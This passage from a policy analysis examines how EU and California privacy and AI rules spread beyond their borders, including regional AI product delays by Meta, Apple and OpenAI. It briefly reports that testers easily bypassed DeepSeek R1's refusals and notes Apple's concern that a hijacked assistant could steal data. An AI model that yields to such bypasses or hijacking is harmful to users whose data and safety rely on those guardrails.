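The two sets of figures on equal treatment are fairly close. In the hand-coded sample of American sites, 92 of 150 (61 percent) gave both groups the same coded rights, compared with the 75 percent of firms that used the same policy. The larger disagreement is over how to interpret these figures. A shared policy is evidence of a Brussels effect only if it contains protections that the company adopted because of EU law, so the high share of identical policies does not by itself show how much protection Americans gained.

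Counting websites also gives a small site the same weight as Google. Frankenreiter acknowledges that four of the five largest online service providers chose to follow the GDPR globally. Because people spend so much of their time online on a few services, the average American might have gained more than the average website's policy suggests. But he argues that those commitments may not last if the companies can easily treat users differently. Airbnb's policy of April 2018, for example, let any user request the deletion of personal data, but from January 2019 the company offered full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions".

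### Why some companies extended European rights

The two teams disagree more seriously about motives. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis consider their results consistent with the cost explanation. They found no evidence that firms follow the GDPR in American policies because they fear a penalty if those policies are applied to EU residents. Marotta-Wurgler told NYU Law that firms were more likely to adopt terms that were cheap to comply with.

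Frankenreiter tested the cost explanation on the 70 American sites that had strengthened protection for at least one group of users. If the cost of a second version were decisive, sites with more European visitors should have been more likely to treat everyone alike, since they had fewer other customers to recover it from. Small sites should also have been more likely to do so, because the cost of separating users by location is largely fixed and a large company can spread it over more customers.

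Neither prediction held. The share of European visitors had no statistically significant effect, and larger sites were more likely to extend the new protections to Americans. In his model, an online shop with 10 percent European users has a 24 percent chance of extending them if it gets 22 million monthly visits, and a 40 percent chance if it gets 113 million. A dating site with the same European share and 22 million monthly visits has an 81 percent chance.

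He suggests that customers of dating and adult sites care a lot about confidentiality, so a strong policy attracts business. These sites probably don't find it unusually hard to tell Europeans from Americans. Very large companies may hope to reassure customers who distrust them, or to persuade American regulators that no new privacy law is needed. If he is right, these companies gained from offering European rights at home, so L, the profit they would lose by using the compliant version elsewhere, was negative. EU law may have supplied the text for their policies without forcing them to use it.

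His sample of seventy sites is small, especially after he divides it by industry. Company size is also an imperfect guide to the cost of separation, because a large company may combine data across many products and find it harder to keep European records apart. The result weakens the cost explanation but, given these limits, does not rule it out.

The cost model can also explain the inexpensive terms that Marotta-Wurgler mentioned, even if D is not large. A company might reasonably tell all its users about a data breach but give only Europeans the rights that cost more to provide.

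Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found that the strongest predictor of European terms in an American firm's privacy policy was whether the firm had a physical presence in the EU. They suggest that professional networks inside the firm spread norms and resources across borders. A lawyer in New York may take the GDPR more seriously if colleagues in Paris keep telling her how important it is. The cost model does not include this channel, and earlier researchers had largely overlooked it.

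Some of the apparent spillover could also reflect firms' fear that the GDPR already applied to their American business. The law covers data handling connected with the activities of an EU branch or subsidiary, and Frankenreiter notes that the precise limits of this rule are unclear. He thinks the EU's highest court is unlikely to apply the law when the customer, the headquarters and the units involved are all outside the EU, but a cautious lawyer at a firm with an office in Paris might not have counted on that in 2018.

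Comparing firms with and without European business helps to separate the GDPR's effects from wider trends. In *Incomplete Contracts and Future Data Usage*, Frankenreiter, Gillis and Svirsky (2023) found that American sites with EU exposure were more likely to delete any mention of a procedure for changing their American privacy policies. Sites without EU exposure moved in the opposite direction. This is good evidence that exposure to Europe affected what companies wrote for Americans. However, it concerns only one type of clause, and it isn't obvious that users are better off without being told how a company will change its policy.

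### What happened to tracking

A website can also respond to the GDPR by collecting less data, whatever its privacy policy says. When someone opens a news site, the page usually contacts other companies' servers to load advertisements, measure traffic or play videos. These third-party requests can reveal details about the visitor's device, and the other company may respond by setting a cookie, a small file that lets it recognise the device later.

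Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, counted the outside domains that 110,706 websites contacted on 33 dates between May 2017 and November 2018. They grouped the sites by the location of the operator and the likely audience, which they inferred from the web address, language and traffic. They then estimated how much these counts changed just after the GDPR took effect, allowing for each group's existing trend.

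| Operator and audience | Does the GDPR apply to this audience? | Outside domains contacted | Outside domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU operator, EU audience | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU operator, non-EU audience | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Non-EU operator, EU audience | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Non-EU operator, non-EU audience | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The study interprets the decline among sites with neither an EU operator nor an EU audience as evidence of a Brussels effect. These sites made up 62 percent of the sample. The estimate is statistically precise, but the decline is less than a third as large as among sites with both.

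The reduction in tracking outside the law's reach was also brief. By November 2018, sites there were contacting many more third-party domains than just before the GDPR. Their cookie use had returned to its earlier level by October, then declined again in all four groups at a time when Safari and Firefox had begun to block some cookies. Where the GDPR applied, cookie use stayed lower throughout. The data end six months after the law took effect.

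Bradford's mechanism also doesn't easily explain a decline at sites without European customers. Companies without European customers have no European version to reuse, so they save nothing by following EU rules. Peukert and colleagues suggest other reasons. A company might want to enter the European market later, or expect its own government to pass a similar law. The GDPR's territorial limits were also unclear in 2018, and some companies may not have known that it didn't apply to them.

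Non-EU sites with a European audience offer a more direct test. Servers in California collected the data, so they recorded what an American visitor would have received. The GDPR does not protect an American in California who visits a site outside the EU, even if the site must protect its French visitors. The 4.5 percent decline at these sites therefore looks like a benefit that companies extended to people the law does not cover.

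Sites with no European operator or audience can serve as a rough comparison group for this test. Their decline was 2.3 percentage points smaller for all outside domains and 3.9 points smaller for those that set cookies. These differences are a reasonable estimate of the market effect if the comparison sites' decline reflects an industry-wide trend, but they understate the GDPR's influence if those sites were also reacting to it.

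Peukert and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a clean control group, because the GDPR could have influenced websites everywhere. They checked other explanations. Facebook's Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal broke in March 2018, but requests to Facebook's servers fell much more after the GDPR took effect than after the scandal. Piracy sites, which operate at the edge of the law, showed no significant change, which makes a general technical cause less likely. A separate dataset that recorded requests from users' own browsers in the EU and the United States also showed a decline.

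Adrian Dabrowski and colleagues, whose work Frankenreiter cites, found that many websites used cookies differently for visitors in the EU and visitors elsewhere. A company can reduce tracking for everyone and reduce it further for Europeans, so less tracking of Americans does not mean that they received the same treatment as Europeans.

The decline in tracking came mostly from sites outside the 1,000 most visited. But in Frankenreiter's sample, the sites with the most visitors were the most likely to extend written rights. The measures and samples differ, but legal risk may help explain the contrast. Under the GDPR, a website can share responsibility for a violation by an outside company whose technology it uses. A small company may find it easier to remove that technology than to investigate the risk, while a large company can pay lawyers to write a global policy and keep its advertising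 tools.

Companies also reduced their connections to Google less than to many of its competitors. Google's share of the market for these outside services rose by about 0.3 percentage points, from just under 30 percent, while the market shrank. Peukert and colleagues think websites may have preferred a large supplier with the resources to handle legal challenges. European law may have changed both which companies collected data from people abroad and how much they collected.

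### Facebook's promises and its contracts

In April 2018, Facebook announced new privacy protections for all its users worldwide. Google made a similar change in May. Frankenreiter points out that both companies had already shown Europeans and Americans essentially the same policy before the GDPR. Updating it for everyone continued that practice, so their decisions are weaker evidence of European influence than they first appear. The GDPR may still have strongly influenced the content of the new policies.

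Before the GDPR took effect, Facebook also moved users in Africa, Asia, Australia and the Middle East from contracts with its European subsidiary to contracts with an American company. The GDPR covers data handling by an EU subsidiary even when the customer lives elsewhere, so those users could otherwise have had a claim to its protection. Some commentators believe Facebook made the change mainly to avoid enforcement.

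The change did not break Facebook's public promise, because a company can offer the same settings worldwide and still limit who can enforce them. If Facebook refused to delete the Nairobi user's data, she could no longer count on a European regulator to order the deletion. She would depend on Kenyan law, American law or Facebook's willingness to keep its promise.

Facebook also treated EU and American users differently in practice, in a way that a comparison of its published policies would not have shown. It stated in April 2018 that it would use facial recognition only for people who had turned the feature on. Users in the EU had to opt in, but the feature was on automatically for many Americans, according to a US government complaint that Frankenreiter cites.

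The US government didn't need a privacy law like the GDPR to act on this promise. The facial recognition claim was among the allegations behind Facebook's $5 billion settlement with the FTC in 2019. A company that copies European wording into its American policy may therefore take on a legal duty in the US, where it can be punished for misleading its customers. That gives cautious companies a reason to include a clause like Pinterest's.

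### Does California's privacy law reach other states?

California's Consumer Privacy Act, which took effect in January 2020, raises the same question within one country. It gives Californians rights to see, delete and transfer their data, and to stop a company from selling it. Companies commonly let people opt out of sales through a "Do Not Sell" link on their websites. Many commentators used the same cost argument to predict effects across the United States.

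Frankenreiter doubts this prediction because of his European results, although he allows that companies may find it harder to separate customers by state than by country. One reason it may be harder is that the California law protects California residents who are temporarily outside the state, as Peukert and colleagues explain. A website that shows the link only to visitors who appear to be connecting from California could hide it from a San Francisco resident on holiday in Nevada. The GDPR creates less of this problem because it depends on where the user is rather than where the user lives.

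A company can avoid the mistake by showing the link to everyone and still refuse requests from people who aren't Californians. A visible link in Ohio is therefore weaker evidence than a successful request from an Ohio resident. Similarly, a company can use the wording of its European policy worldwide without extending the right it describes to everyone.

*Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time* distinguishes two possible spillovers. A company covered by the law may offer the same rights to customers in other states, or a company outside the law's scope may offer them too. Only the first fits the theory of uniform compliance. The second is more likely to come from imitation, uncertainty about the law or a software supplier's standard tool.

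Timing complicates any such measurement, because Colorado, Virginia and Utah had privacy laws of their own by 2023. A website may have started showing a link to visitors in Denver in response to California's law, but once Colorado's law applies, the company may be showing it to obey that law instead. To isolate a California effect, a researcher needs observations from before the other state's law took effect or from states that still have no such law.

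### Wording, rights and data collection

How far a privacy rule spreads depends on what it requires a company to do. Wording is the cheapest part to extend, because once lawyers have written a policy for Europe, a company can publish it in the United States at almost no cost and avoid maintaining two documents. But the company can also add a sentence that gives only Europeans the protections that are expensive to provide. Researchers who measure how similar the wording is will therefore tend to find more European influence than those who check what Americans can demand from companies.

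User rights are easier to confine to one region because a company can ask where a person lives before it responds to a request. Each request to copy or delete data costs the company money, and granting it may also mean losing valuable data. The company therefore has good reason to limit a right to Europe even if its policy is global. Companies that extend such rights may do so to earn trust or to discourage regulation at home, and they can reverse that decision, as Airbnb did.

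Data collection depends more on how a website works. An outside tracking tool may be part of the code that every visitor loads, so removing it would protect people in Chicago as well as Paris. Frankenreiter concedes that his policy texts would not show such changes, and that companies may find it harder to limit them to one group. The same could be true of internal procedures, such as appointing a data protection officer, which the GDPR requires of some organisations.

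Even so, a technical change may not be permanent or universal. Websites can load different tools for different visitors, and sites beyond the GDPR's reach soon returned to their earlier level of tracking. Davis and Marotta-Wurgler don't think such spillovers make domestic law unnecessary. Davis told NYU Law that the United States still had legislative work to do, and that voluntary adoption could help or hinder it. Companies that already follow some European rules might accept a federal privacy law more readily, but legislators might also feel less need to pass one.

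## AI products released late, altered or withheld by region

In 2018, a website operator could treat Europeans differently by adding a clause to its privacy policy. An AI developer can also delay a product in Europe or release it there with some functions missing, as Google, Meta, OpenAI and Apple have all done since 2023. European law has usually been blamed.

Press coverage is a poor guide to how often companies delay, alter or withhold AI products by region. Newspapers across Europe report it when Apple leaves a feature off European iPhones, but they don't report that a developer released the same model in Europe and the US on the same day. To estimate a rate, researchers have to count those releases too.

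### A count of 375 model releases

In June 2026, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. GovAI looked for models that reached the EU or the UK later than the United States, or never, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason. It found that the companies had delayed or withheld 11 percent of releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK.

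About nine in ten releases therefore reached the EU without a recorded delay. Access to the most capable models was even better. GovAI checked which model ranked highest at each point in time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI ability. British users never waited for the top model. EU users waited once, for 71 days in 2024, when Anthropic held back the web version of Claude 3 Opus, though European developers could build applications on the model as soon as Americans could.

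Of the four companies, Meta delayed or withheld the largest share of its releases, about 26 percent in the EU and 15 percent in the UK.

The dataset contains 68 cases of delayed or withheld release. This figure seems to count EU and UK cases separately, since 11 and 7 percent of 375 are about 41 and 26. GovAI tentatively names regulation as the main cause of 56 of them. Nine others had another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready. Data protection law was the most important regulatory barrier, especially where it restricted training on personal data. Products that handle images, audio or live video met more obstacles than text products did.

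GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had delayed any release. Figueiredo (2026), writing for MLex, a regulatory news service, gave the cause in her headline as "GDPR — not AI Act". But the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the study, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. The finding is therefore weak evidence of how companies will behave now that the Commission can.

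The gap between the EU and the UK is informative because their data protection laws are so similar. Britain adopted the GDPR before it left the EU. GovAI found more withdrawals from the EU than from the UK, although Bradford's market-size condition would predict fewer because the EU is the larger market. GovAI attributes the difference to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and to slower answers from regulators there about how the law applies to language models. Language may also explain a little of the difference, since an English-only product is ready for Britain before it is ready for most of the EU.

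Delays also became less common. GovAI found no publicly released model that a company delayed or withheld in either market in the first five months of 2026. Companies may have become better at compliance and more eager to sell everywhere, or regulators may have made the rules clearer. If clearer rules were the reason, some companies had been waiting to learn what the law required, as Siegmann and Anderljung expected.

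These figures come from a report that has not been formally peer reviewed, and public sources about a delay often consist of the company's own explanation. A minor model counts as much as a flagship. The sample also leaves out Apple, whose dispute with the EU is the best-known recent case. More importantly, a same-day release is not evidence of a Brussels effect, because the developer may have built its model to meet European rules and sold it everywhere, or the rules may have required no change.

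John Lidiard, who co-wrote the report, said policymakers should consider delayed access when designing AI rules (Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*). Consumers may notice such delays more often than one would expect from GovAI's numbers. According to Euronews (2025), major American technology launches typically reach the EU three to five months late, though regulation is not always the reason. Both estimates can be right, because European developers may get access to a model at once while the consumer product built on it arrives later, as happened with Claude 3 Opus.

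### The cases that made news

Individual cases add what the count leaves out, namely which part of the product differed and what each side said about it.

| Product | What differed | Law or reason cited | Delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, Google's chatbot (2023) | Not available in the EU | GDPR | About two months behind most countries | Released in the EU in July 2023 |
| Meta AI, an assistant (2023–2025) | Not available in the EU, then text only | Dispute over training on Europeans' posts | About 18 months | Released in March 2025 |
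| Llama models that handle images (Meta, 2024–2025) | Licence excluded developers in the EU | "Unpredictable" regulation | No end date | Llama 4 left out Europe too |
| Advanced Voice Mode in ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2024) | Not available in the EU | AI Act | About a month | Released in October 2024 |
| AI Overviews in Google search | Not available in the EU, then in eight countries | EU regulation in general | About nine months | Partial release in 2025 |
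| Apple Intelligence (2024) | Missing from iPhones in the EU | Digital Markets Act | About five months | Released in March 2025 |
| Siri AI (Apple, 2026) | Missing from iPhones and iPads in the EU, available on Macs | Digital Markets Act | No date set | Talks continue |
| Muse, an AI agent (Meta, 2026) | Available only in the US at first | None given | About 11 weeks for the UK | Released in the UK in November 2026 |

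TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports delays to Meta AI and to AI Overviews, Google's AI-generated summaries above search results. It also contrasts the companies' complaints with civil society groups' view that safety should come first.

In November 2024, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) linked Apple's delays to the Digital Markets Act, OpenAI's to the AI Act and Meta's to the GDPR. The OpenAI attribution is the least convincing, because the AI Act's first bans did not apply until February 2025. A company may reasonably prepare for a law before it applies, but OpenAI released its voice feature in the EU before the bans applied, so they are unlikely to have been a lasting obstacle.

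The availability of AI features can also differ between US states. When Meta tested facial recognition for verifying users' identity, it left out the EU, the UK, Texas and Illinois, where it was still talking to regulators. Texas and Illinois both have laws on biometric data. Meta could evidently exclude users by state, so a strict state law does not force a company to change a feature for the whole country.

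According to the Washington think tank CEPA, many European policymakers believe that American companies hold some products back to discredit the EU's rules. The companies say they are being cautious, and cite the GDPR, the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act. The disputes with Meta and Apple offer some evidence on who is right.

### Meta's assistant and its open models

In 2024, Meta planned to bring its AI assistant to Europe. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta under the GDPR, asked the company to delay training its models on posts by adult Europeans on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta then suspended the launch. A month later, Meta said it would not release its new multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. It blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to Engadget's *Meta AI is coming to Europe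 this week*.

The Irish request concerned training data, so it does not fully explain why Europeans had to wait for the assistant. Meta was already offering Americans a version that had not been trained on the disputed posts, and could in principle have offered Europeans the same one, unless it expected regulators to object to that too. When Meta launched the assistant in 41 European countries, it offered only text queries, in six languages, and said that it hoped to reach "parity with the US". The text-only limit fits GovAI's finding that images and audio face greater barriers.

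Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models for others to download, so it could not withhold them by disabling accounts or features. Instead, its terms for the multimodal models in Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 denied a licence to people living in the EU and companies based there, but allowed Europeans to use products that others had built on the models. A Chicago company could therefore sell an application in Paris that describes photographs, even though a Paris company could not lawfully build the same application on these models.

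Meta did not train a European version of the model. It barred Europeans from using the files that everyone else downloaded, which mainly hurt European developers. The exclusion did little to protect other people in Europe, who could still use the model through someone else's product, and it gave users outside Europe no additional protection.

The training dispute may nevertheless have affected people outside Europe. During its pause, Meta did not use European users' posts to train its models, which it also offered in America. Unless Meta trained a second model with the disputed posts for other markets, a European objection shaped the model that everyone received. The cost of training a second model would be a good reason to train only one, since the missing posts probably made little difference to customers abroad. Leaving the posts out benefited the Europeans who wrote them, wherever people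 used the model.

### Apple and the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU competition law for the largest digital platforms. It requires Apple to let rival services use the iPhone and iPad functions that Apple's own services use. The most prominent AI product now missing from Europe is missing because of the DMA, even though the law is not about AI safety or privacy.

On 8 June 2026, Apple introduced Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its voice assistant, and said it would leave the product off iPhones and iPads in the EU. Apple blamed regulators in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), saying they had rejected every solution it proposed. EU users would still get Siri AI on Macs and on Apple's Vision headset. It was the second such delay, as Stan (2026) notes in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, and this time Apple gave no timetable.

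Apple says the Commission's reading of the DMA would force it to give any AI system "nearly unlimited access to a user's device", according to Engadget's *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely*. A rival assistant could then read and send messages, make purchases and act inside other apps. According to PhoneArena's *Apple says Siri AI will be delayed in the European Union*, Apple's reasons include the risk that an attacker who hijacked the assistant could steal personal data or change account settings.

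Apple proposed that rival assistants be required to use an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, to reach the functions that Siri AI uses. It offered to launch Siri AI in the EU and phase in this access over 18 months. Apple's assistant could have won users while competitors waited for full access, which may help explain why a competition regulator refused.

The Commission rejects Apple's account. Its spokesman Ricardo Cardoso said that nothing in the DMA prevents Apple from introducing new products, and that the company had not developed proposals that complied with the law, according to InfoCom's *Νέα αντιπαράθεση Apple και ΕΕ για το Siri AI και τον DMA* (2026). Lefebvre (2026), in *Siri AI en Europe*, contrasts Apple's story with the Commission's question-and-answer page. Pplware's *Não está fácil! Apple e UE já se reuniram 250 vezes* reports the Commission's official position that Apple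 itself decided to withhold Siri AI. By September, a Commission spokesperson was calling Apple's explanation an excuse for the company to postpone its duties.

The two accounts are partly compatible. The DMA allows Siri AI, but on a condition that Apple has so far refused to meet. It is harder to tell whether Apple refuses because the condition is unsafe or because it would help competitors.

Apple offers Siri AI on Macs in the same countries where it withholds it from iPhones, so neither the European market nor the model itself can be the reason. On Macs, Apple doesn't face the same requirement to open up the assistant. Unfinished software cannot explain the difference either, although the German technology blog mobiFlip, in *Apple und Siri AI in der EU*, suspects that Apple hadn't finished the product and used the EU as a scapegoat. Siri AI did work fully only in American English at first,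 according to Heute's *Apple-KI*, but Apple released it on iPhones elsewhere in that condition.

It is harder to tell whether the safety concern is genuine. PhoneArena's writer thinks Apple mainly fears its customers will abandon Siri for competitors such as Gemini or Claude. Punto Informatico's *Braccio di ferro tra Apple e UE* reports that Mark Gurman, Bloomberg's Apple specialist, believes the company wants frustrated customers to pressure the Commission. Apple also withheld Siri AI from China, saying briefly that it was working through regulatory requirements, and PhoneArena points out that it published no detailed statement about that decision. A company that hoped to change EU policy through public opinion would behave this way, but Apple might also have other reasons to speak more cautiously about the Chinese government.

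Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, and Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, discussed Siri AI by video on 30 June, but it remained blocked in the EU, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks*. Apple released the new iPhone software on 14 September, still without the assistant in the EU. Gurman's best case is a European launch at the end of March 2027, based on the roughly five months Apple Intelligence took to reach the EU. At a later product event, Apple said it was working constructively with the EU, but its small print excluded the EU from sales of HomeView, a tablet with a built-in speaker, according to mobiFlip's *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU*.

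A company that can withhold one feature and still sell the product has much less to lose than one that must leave the market. Bradford's market-size argument doesn't account for this difference, because it assumes that a company would rather obey than lose a large market. In this dispute, Apple risks only part of the European market, because Europeans can still buy an iPhone 18 Pro. Siri AI comes free with the phone, so Apple directly loses only the sales to customers who now postpone an upgrade or choose another brand.

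Apple's compromise would not have spread the European rule either, because the company offered the Trusted System Agent only for devices in the EU. It has applied other parts of the DMA in the same way. EU customers can install apps from alternative stores and websites, and developers there can use other payment systems, under commercial terms that Apple wrote for the EU. Depending on the feature, Apple has either limited the change to the EU or withheld the feature there, and it has not extended European access rights to iPhone owners in the United States.

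### Flagship releases in late 2026

GovAI's data end in May 2026, so they leave out the autumn's releases. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the EU has no check that a developer must pass before release, so European law gave OpenAI no formal reason to wait.

OpenAI at first restricted access to GPT-6 Astra mainly by type of customer. Sweetman and Moneypenny (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, announced that Microsoft would offer the model through a limited-access programme. Most paying ChatGPT users, wherever they lived, had to wait, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "messy" rollout, according to The AI Downside's *OpenAI Launched GPT-6 Astra to Headlines, Not to Paying Users* (2026). The blog also claims that Astra did not reach Europe because OpenAI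 offered no option to keep customers' data in the EU.

The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Some European businesses need local data storage before they can use a model, but most individual subscribers don't. The Romanian news agency Mediafax later published instructions for using the model in ChatGPT, *GPT-6 Astra a ajuns în ChatGPT*, which suggests that its readers had access. This evidence is indirect and doesn't show how long Europeans waited. If the blog is right about storage, OpenAI launched the same model across regions but handled data differently.

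Companies have also begun to limit their most dangerous models to selected organisations. GovAI lists Claude Mythos, GPT-5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind as examples from early 2026, but does not count them as delayed public releases. An organisation's location can still affect when it gets access, and Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) describes one such delay. GovAI now thinks American national security concerns may be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation.

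Meta released its Muse Spark 1.3 model to developers on 2 September 2026, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026). Six days later, in *Introducing Muse* (2026), it announced Muse, a consumer agent that can send emails, shop and book travel. Meta had planned to launch the agent in April but postponed it to improve security, according to a Reuters report carried by Știrile ProTV's *Meta a lansat „Muse", agentul IA care poate trimite emailuri*. The delay affected everyone, but at launch Meta offered the agent only in the United States.

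Meta's AI agent, Muse, reached British users in November, as The News' *Mark Zuckerberg brings AI-powered shopping to UK with Muse* reports. Before the launch, Meta held talks with Britain's data protection and competition regulators. It agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, and changed its terms and conditions after the competition authority intervened to make them fairer, according to The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners*. Reuters had reported errors in the agent, including random bank balances in a message to one employee. Most came from a bug that Meta has since fixed.

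Pressure from talks like these can produce a de facto effect. If Meta also gave Americans the fairer terms, British regulators would have improved a contract outside their jurisdiction. If it used them only in Britain, the terms would be split by region, like Pinterest's privacy clause. Either way, Meta changed the contract and its reporting duties, and the agent still runs on Muse Spark.

### What differs in China

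China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values" in the content their services generate. The measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not require a Chinese company to give a customer in Nairobi the same answers as a customer in Shanghai.

How much a Chinese content rule affects users in Nairobi depends on whether the developer applies it in the app or in training. A filter in an app for the Chinese market affects only that app's users. But many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and if they trained a model to avoid forbidden subjects, anyone who downloads it gets that behaviour unless they retrain the model. A rule applied in training can therefore spread even to places where customers would prefer a model without it.

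The safety measures in these models spread in the same way. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) says that Chinese open models ship with weaker guardrails than their Western counterparts. It cites tests by the security company Palo Alto Networks, which found that users could easily get around the refusals of DeepSeek's R1 model. The EU AI Act exempts open models from some duties unless they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. Even then, a regulator would struggle to recall weights that people have already downloaded.

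Chinese developers also have little European business to protect. Their chatbots receive 0.03 percent of European chatbot traffic, according to figures Nagrath cites. Among German companies that use AI, 2 percent rely on DeepSeek and 1 percent on Qwen, another Chinese model, while more than 76 percent rely on American models. The traffic figures exclude people who run downloaded models on their own computers, but those users pay the developers nothing. In the cost model, their profit from the strict market is close to zero, so they have almost no reason to comply in Europe, let alone extend European rules to other customers.

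Apple sells iPhones in China but has withheld Siri AI and its other new Apple Intelligence features there, on both iPhones and Macs. Chinese rules have therefore kept more of Apple's AI off the market than the EU's Digital Markets Act has. Customers in other countries still received the features that Apple withheld.

### Which part of the product companies changed

Almost all these differences are in the layers around the model. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic changed when a service opened. Meta removed image functions from its assistant and changed the licence for its downloadable models. Apple withheld an assistant from two kinds of device. An opinion article in The Brussels Times describes the same pattern more broadly, with some American companies redesigning only the services that Europeans use while opposition to EU rules grew in Washington.

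None of the companies in the table is known to have trained a separate model for Europe. This fits the prediction that early forking is too expensive, but the table contains only cases that attracted attention, so it can't show how often companies train separate models. GovAI's larger sample records when models became available, not whether they behaved the same in each region. If a developer launched a model worldwide on one day but applied a stricter filter to European accounts, the difference would not show up in the release dates. To find such differences, researchers would have to send the same requests from several countries and compare the answers, much as others compared cookies on websites after the GDPR.

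## Whether other governments copied the EU act or California's law

A company can limit its compliance with a European rule to Europe only until another legislature passes the same rule. Data protection is the usual benchmark for this de jure effect. By early 2023, Graham Greenleaf had counted 162 countries with a data privacy law. Many of these laws are older than the GDPR, and some follow the 1995 EU directive it replaced, so the GDPR did not inspire all of them. But *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes the GDPR as an increasingly accepted model around the world and attributes this to the Brussels effect.

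Governments had practical reasons to model their laws on the GDPR. When the Commission decides that a country's protection of personal data is "adequate", companies may send data there from the EU without special contracts. Japan obtained such a decision in 2019 and South Korea in 2021. Exporters that already complied with the GDPR had less to fear from a similar law at home, and a ministry with few specialists could adapt an existing text instead of drafting its own. Critics cited by Okolo and Raji warn that copied data laws can fit badly with local customs, economies and enforcement capacity.

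Copying the AI Act brings no comparable reward, since a developer in Nairobi must meet the Act's rules to sell in France whatever Kenyan law requires. A government that copies the Act presumably wants those rules at home or wants to avoid the work of writing its own.

### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on AI laws outside the United States and China. It covers jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but have some influence as markets or rule-makers, including the EU itself, France, Germany, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria.

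Other trackers record which AI laws a country has. Schwab and colleagues went through each text clause by clause, looking for four kinds of rule on general-purpose AI:

- duties to assess large-scale risks
- duties to test models or verify claims about them
- prohibitions, and arrangements to detect breaches
- duties to report serious incidents

For each rule, they recorded who had to act, whether the rule was legally binding, and what happened to those who ignored it. They also recorded completed searches that found nothing. By 30 July 2026, they had 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills containing 382 relevant provisions.

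Governments have mostly addressed the same subjects without creating legal duties. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions of all four kinds, counting EU law that applies directly in France and Germany. But only 85 of the 382 provisions (22 percent) were in binding law. The EU had 26 of those and Brazil had 18, while ten jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own. Britain had 44 provisions, 12 of them binding, but none of the 12 imposed a duty on providers of general-purpose models.

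The AI Act's category of general-purpose models is the part that matters most to frontier developers, and it has spread least. Some governments took up the Act's category of high-risk uses, but none outside the EU adopted the general-purpose category by name. Governments that defined the technology usually defined "generative AI" by what it produces, such as text or images. Only the EU and South Korea use a property of the model itself, such as the computing power used to train it, to decide whether a duty applies.

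Outside the EU, no government in the sample had a law in force that required model providers to report serious incidents. According to the abstract, none required developers to test their models either, but the paper's findings list Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as such a requirement, so South Korea is a partial exception.

These figures favour the EU, as Schwab and colleagues acknowledge, because their categories came partly from the AI Act. The figures also record legal form, which can understate how much pressure a company feels. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey", and in the United Arab Emirates a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance note risks losing its licence.

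Similar subject matter is also weak evidence of copying, because many governments drew on the OECD's definitions and on the Hiroshima process, a 2023 G7 initiative that covered the most advanced AI systems before the EU adopted its Act. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy shares some wording with the AI Act, according to Okolo and Raji, but it sorts risks differently. Its categories include environmental harm, such as data centres that threaten water supplies, and harm to African values. A researcher who searched only for shared phrases would overestimate European influence on the strategy.

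### What South Korea, Brazil, Canada and Vietnam took

South Korea has come closest to the EU's approach to models. Its parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the government issued an enforcement decree in January 2026. Like the EU, South Korea uses a computing threshold and lets officials designate models. But its threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, and a model must also be state of the art and meet a severity test. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore normally face the EU's strictest duties but not South Korea's, although EU rules let its developer try to show that it poses no systemic risk.

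South Korea left out much of the EU act's enforcement system. Anda Bologa of CEPA points out that developers of "high-impact" systems need no outside audit before release, and that the Korean act contains none of the EU's outright bans. Fines are capped at ₩30 million (about €21,000), a negligible amount for a frontier developer, whereas EU fines can rise with a company's turnover. The Korean act also created no channel for reporting serious incidents. The only one Schwab and colleagues found was in voluntary guidelines for financial companies.

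A Brazilian bill introduced in 2023 sorts AI into excessive, high and lower risk, much as the EU does. The Senate approved it in late 2024, after industry pressure had weakened some of the high-risk rules, but it was still in committee in the lower house in July 2026. Brazil's binding AI rules come from other bodies. The National Council of Justice requires courts to audit their own AI systems and report harmful incidents within 72 hours, and the electoral court has rules on synthetic campaign material. These rules bind courts and people who distribute election material, so they place no duties on frontier developers as makers of models.

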